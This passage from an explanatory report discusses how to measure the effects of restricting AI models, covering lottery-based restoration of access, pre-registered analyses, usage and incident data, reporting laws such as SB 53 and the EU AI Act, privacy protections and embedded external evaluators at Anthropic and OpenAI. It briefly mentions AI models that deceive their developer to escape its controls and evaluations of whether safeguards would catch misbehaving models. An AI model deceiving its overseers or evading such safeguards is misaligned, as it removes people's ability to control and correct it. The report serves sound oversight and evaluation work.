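METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made refusals more common. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

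Holding back tasks biases the result because developers choose which tasks to hold back. If AI saves 30% of the time on half of all tasks and 5% on the other half, the average saving is 17.5%. If developers hold back half of the tasks in the first group, the average saving on the remaining tasks is 13.3%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and supports this explanation. It estimates a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

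METR is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments and returning to tasks that the researchers set. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would prevent them from picking tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to join.

A restriction avoids part of this problem because nobody has to volunteer for it, but customers can still leave. If the ten organisations that most need the model cancel their contracts while waiting, and the developer drops them from the analysis, the waiting group will be left with those that cope best without the model, which will then look less useful than it is. The analysis should keep every organisation in the group that the lottery assigned it to, and measure outcomes from a source that remains available after a customer leaves, such as public code repositories.

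### Writing the plan before the emergency

Even with a lottery, an analyst who tries several outcomes and periods can find a significant result by chance. Researchers can limit this risk through advance registration, which means publishing a dated plan before they see any results. The plan fixes the main outcome, the period, the organisations included and the calculation. The researchers can still explore other outcomes, but readers can tell which analysis was planned. If a rival releases a model in week 2, the researchers can add a dated amendment to the plan before they look at the data.

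The plan should also give the minimum detectable effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05. This raises the minimum detectable effect from 2.8 to about 3.65 standard errors. In week 2 of the example, with the adjustment for earlier output, it rises from 3.5 to 4.5 fixes, so the study could still detect an effect of 5 fixes.

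Nobody can write a careful plan in the hours before a shutdown, but a developer can prepare most of it months earlier. Public-health researchers learned this from experience. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, some British studies started too late to influence early treatment, and funders later prepared a set of projects that could wait in reserve for the next one. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review of measures against COVID-19, found the evidence on individual measures weak and called for more "sleeper" protocols of this kind. A template for AI restrictions could look like this:

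| Decision | Written in advance | Added during the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All organisations that used the model in the previous four weeks | The list, fixed on the day of the shutdown |
| Who goes first | Hospitals, emergency services and security teams under attack | Their names |
| Order of return | A lottery in four equal groups, using a random number the developer can't choose | The date of the draw |
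| Main outcome | Finished work per organisation per week | Nothing |
| Period | From the first group's return until the last group's return | The dates |
| Analysis | Same-week differences, adjusted for output before the shutdown, with a test that repeats the lottery | Dated amendments |
| When to stop | Conditions for withdrawing access again or ending the wait early | The person who decides |

With this template, the only work left during the emergency is to make a list, hold a draw and set a few dates. The regulator can approve the ethical rules beforehand, when nobody knows which customers will have to wait. The developer can also rehearse the procedure on the staged release of an ordinary feature, which would show whether its systems can restore access to exactly the chosen customers.

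## The data that labs and regulators would need

Every design described so far depends on records from before the restriction. Within days, a developer can organise a lottery for restoring access, but it can't go back and record what customers were doing in the months before the shutdown.

### A minimum dataset

Eight kinds of record would prevent the most common errors. The "finest useful detail" is often coarser than what companies already log.

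| Item | Finest useful detail | Who holds it | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change in access | To the minute, by model, region, customer type and platform | Developer, cloud platforms | Counting days with access as days without it, or the reverse |
| Model that answered | Each request, with the model version and any rerouting | Developer | Attributing a weaker model's answers to a stronger one |
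| Use before, during and after | Daily, per customer, from at least six months before | Developer, cloud platforms | Mistaking a trend or weekly cycle for an effect |
| Attempts to reach the restricted model | Number of accounts per day | Developer | Confusing people who lost interest with people who were shut out |
| Total activity | Daily sessions, by type of use | Developer | Mistaking less use for safer use |
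| Incident dates | Day each incident occurred, was detected and was reported | Developer, victims, regulators | Mistaking a change in reporting for a change in harm |
| Use of rival services | Weekly, per customer or region | Rival developers, survey companies | Assuming that customers who switched had stopped using AI |
| Computing time lost in a training halt | Daily, as a share of what was planned | Developer | Treating the length of a halt as the amount of training lost |

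The access log needs separate entries for each platform, because a model can return to different platforms at different times, as happened when Fable 5 returned to Amazon Bedrock. It should also include the time of each announcement, so that researchers can use data from before the announcement as their baseline.

Records of daily use should cover all of a developer's models. Fable 5 had almost no usage history, but many of its users had presumably worked with older Claude models for months, and records of that earlier use would show which customers were growing and which relied most on AI. The records should go back at least six months. A full year allows twice as many placebo tests and covers the same season one year earlier.

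Once a model is off, failed attempts to reach it are the most direct sign of how many people still want to use it. But a single program that retries once a minute sends 1,440 requests a day, so researchers should count accounts instead of requests.

Calculating an incident rate requires data on total activity. Suppose a developer finds 40 cases of misuse in 20 million sessions before a restriction and 30 cases in 12 million sessions during it. Cases fell by 25%, but the rate rose from 2 to 2.5 per million sessions. The restriction may have prevented harm by reducing use, while the remaining use became riskier, perhaps because casual users left and determined attackers stayed.

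Data on the use of rival services is the hardest to obtain, because no company can see what its customers do elsewhere. If 1,000 accounts become inactive after a shutdown, the developer can't tell whether their owners stopped using AI or moved to a competitor. An independent body could match accounts across companies using a scrambled version of each email address, but this would miss people who use different addresses for different services. Device panels like those in Valet's study of the Meta outage are easier to arrange, but they are small and rarely cover work computers.

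### What the companies publish

Anthropic publishes usage data mainly through the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies samples of conversations by task and place. Most of its reports have been snapshots. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 January, describes use in November 2025. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 24 March, covers 5 to 12 February, so its newest data were 40 days old on publication.

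The samples are large enough to study a short restriction. With a million conversations, the estimated share for a task that accounts for 35% of use has a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. With one day's conversations, an eighth of that sample, the standard error would be 0.13 points. But the reports mainly give shares of use instead of totals. If a suspension reduced every kind of use by 20%, all the shares would stay the same.

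Usage shares also change for reasons unrelated to access. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations on Claude's consumer site in November to 12% in February, and Anthropic attributes part of the fall to students' winter breaks. With one week of data every few months, a researcher could easily mistake the effect of a school holiday for the effect of a restriction.

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations often enough to see hourly patterns, but it released the data as monthly figures, which would mix the suspension with the other 12 days of June. In mid-November, the index's public dashboard was still dated 26 June, which was before the suspension ended.

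OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, September 2025) covers the period from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to mid-2025. It shows growth in total messages, but only for consumer accounts. It compares countries by income group, so researchers can't use its published figures to isolate Italy's usage during the 2023 ban.

Neither publication could have measured an 18-day suspension of one model, because neither gives daily use by model. Anthropic could probably have measured at least the change in use with the hourly data behind its index.

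### Status pages, GitHub and web traffic

Outside researchers mostly rely on three other sources. Status pages show exactly when many outages happened, but not how many people were using the service.

GitHub's public activity records are available by the hour and go back many years. They leave out private repositories, where companies keep much of their commercial code. The date on a commit normally comes from the developer's computer and can be days earlier than the upload. A commit dated 11 June might reach GitHub on 15 June, so a study of the Fable 5 suspension has to decide which date to use. The commit date is usually closer to when the work was done, but developers can alter it. GitHub records the upload time itself.

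Companies such as Similarweb estimate visits to websites, partly from panels of internet users. Their estimates can show a sudden fall in visits to a chatbot from one country, though they may assign VPN users to the wrong country. They largely miss requests that other software sends directly to a model. They also can't show which model a visitor used. Claude's website stayed open during the suspension of Fable 5, so the suspension might hardly have changed the estimates.

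### What the law requires

Several laws require developers to report serious AI incidents to the authorities. The EU AI Act (2024) has detailed reporting rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for those reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

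| Rule | Incidents covered | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of a model's weights | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |
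| SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Within 72 hours |

These deadlines generally start when the developer learns of the incident or establishes that it happened, so a developer that discovers an incident after six months can still report it on time. SB 53 requires the report to include the date of the incident, and the EU code calls for start and end dates. But SB 53 doesn't require the date of detection, which researchers need to correct for reporting delays.

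The high thresholds for reporting incidents are a bigger obstacle to measuring a restriction's effect. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Separate categories cover catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone may not qualify. Qualifying incidents are likely to be so rare that a study of a short restriction couldn't detect even a halving in their number.

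Researchers also can't see most of the reports. California exempts them from its public-records law, and the state's emergency-services office will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

The EU's AI Office has broader powers to obtain data. It can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and appoint independent experts to help. It could presumably request some usage logs if they were relevant to compliance or to a serious risk. The AI Act gives independent researchers no such right, although the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines.

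The AI Act also requires companies to keep automatic logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, and these logs would make a usable baseline. But most general chatbots and coding assistants are not classed as high-risk. None of these laws requires developers to publish a history of access changes, daily use or failed attempts to reach a withdrawn model.

### Using sensitive records

Much of this information is private or commercially valuable, but researchers rarely need raw records. The simplest protection is to publish group totals and omit any group that is too small. Chatterji and colleagues linked some ChatGPT users to employment data in a secure environment and reported results only for groups of at least 100 people.

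Hiding figures for small groups can bias a study of a restriction, because the restriction itself can shrink groups below the cutoff. Suppose ten regions each have 12 active customers, and the developer hides every figure below 10. During the restriction, five regions fall to 8 customers and disappear from the data, while the other five stay at 12. The visible regions show no change, although the total has fallen from 120 to 100. The developer should instead merge small regions based on their size before the restriction and keep the same groups throughout.

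A second protection is to add random noise. Differential privacy is a formal version of this, in which removing any one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. For a common kind of noise, called Laplace noise, the standard deviation is:

√2 × Δ / ε

Here Δ is the most that one person can change the published figure. Suppose a developer wants to publish the number of active users in a region on each of 18 days, with a total ε of 1. One person could appear in all 18 counts, so each count gets an ε of only 1/18, and its noise has a standard deviation of about 25 users. Averaging the 18 counts reduces this to 6. If the developer publishes only the 18-day average, Δ is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.4 users.

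In a region with 10,000 daily users, the noise hardly matters with either the daily counts or the single average. In a region with 50, noise alone would make the minimum detectable effect about 34% with the daily counts and 8% with the single average. This is another reason to register the analysis in advance, because researchers who know which figure they need can request only that figure. If they request only the average, however, they can't see whether the effect faded from day to day.

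Protecting a whole organisation requires more noise, because one large customer may send thousands of times as many requests as another. Developers can cap how much each organisation contributes to a total, but a cap distorts the results for heavy users, who may be the most affected by a restriction.

Some studies need individual records, for example to follow the same customer from one model to another. National statistical offices already let approved researchers work on confidential data in a secure room or through a locked-down remote connection, and staff check every table before releasing it. A developer could do the same without showing researchers any conversations. Most studies would need only a random account number, a date, the model used, the number of requests and a few facts about the customer.

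Alternatively, researchers can write the analysis and let the developer run it. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a similar arrangement that Anthropic tried that year. Three outside groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data with its privacy-preserving tool, and the groups analysed the aggregated results. For a study of a restriction, the developer could first supply made-up data in the same format as the real data, so that researchers can test their code without seeing real customers' data.

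When the developer runs the code, outsiders have to trust that it used complete and unaltered logs. They can check part of this by opening test accounts, sending a known number of requests and confirming that the totals include them. The developer can also publish a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed the file. A fingerprint doesn't prove that the original log was accurate, but it prevents anyone from changing the log unnoticed after a restriction becomes controversial.

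### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the agreements, using EconoTimes' report *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

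| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety evaluations and many transcripts |
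| What the company can redact | Predefined categories of sensitive information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other terms of publication | Anthropic can't veto findings, but decides what falls within the categories | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

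METR's first major report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is close to what researchers would need to know to study a training halt. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

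A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. In a letter of reply, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report because the missing information could help other AI developers move faster. White confirmed METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the evidence for the estimate.

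OpenAI's agreements drew more criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for further access. However, Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, and OpenAI doesn't pay it. The full report also goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

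Publishing findings can also take time. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants a chance to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it makes less sense for an estimate of how much a suspension cost customers, where there is nothing to fix.

OpenAI's four assessments focus on whether models behave as intended in training and internal use, and whether safeguards would catch them if they didn't. None is mainly about customers or changes in their access, so an evaluator who wanted to study a restriction would need a separate agreement covering the access log and records of daily use. The agreement should be in place before the restriction begins, when neither side knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

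### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have good reason to protect some of these data, since daily traffic by model and country would show rivals which products are growing. But most studies of a restriction estimate a percentage change, so a developer can set average use before the restriction to 100, report all figures relative to that, and wait three months before publishing them. These precautions work less well for training halts, because even the share of planned computing time that a company lost could reveal its schedule. An evaluator inside the company may have to calculate that share and publish only a range.

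Security is a stronger objection for some items. A list of organisations with access to a model like Mythos 5 could tell attackers whom to target, and a detailed record of blocked requests could show which wording gets through. Publishing only customer types and daily counts avoids most of this danger. The people who analyse the full records need good security too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A dataset without conversations or model weights would do far less damage if it leaked.

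Storage should cost little. For a random sample of one million accounts and five models, storing one row per account, model and day would produce about 1.8 billion rows a year. At 50 bytes a row, that is roughly 90 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Staff to maintain the records, check results and answer researchers' questions would cost more. That expense is still modest compared with the $1 billion or more that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

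### Who should hold the records

Developers and governments both have a stake in the findings. A developer may want to show that a restriction ordered by a government was costly, or that one it chose itself prevented harm. The US government ordered the June 2026 suspension, so a US agency that controlled the only data on the suspension would be judging its own government's decision.

An independent non-profit such as METR is a possible alternative. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that refusing payment isn't enough, because some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR has worked in a building that also hosts some of those employees,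 and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The risk of losing access matters most for a study of a restriction, because a developer could end the arrangement just as the results became unfavorable to it, and only a legal right to the data would solve that problem.

A better arrangement would have the developer keep the raw logs, with a legal duty not to delete them. Each month, the developer would send the daily account-level file, without conversations, to a national statistical office or another body legally independent of both the developer and the regulator. That body would run registered analyses and decide on disputed redactions. Technical evaluators inside the company would check that the file matched the logs. Public money or a levy on all large developers would pay for the arrangement, so no company could threaten to withdraw its funding.

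Statistical offices are experienced with confidential business data but have little experience with AI systems, and a national office may have no right to data about customers abroad. Funding is also unsettled. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could fund such evaluators and keep them independent.

An outside body could also collect data on the use of rival services, since competitors are unlikely to share customer records with one another. AI companies have cooperated with an outside body before, though not by sharing customer data. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). To measure substitution, each company would need to provide a weekly count of how many customers affected by a restriction had become more active on its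 service, which is much less sensitive than access to internal models.
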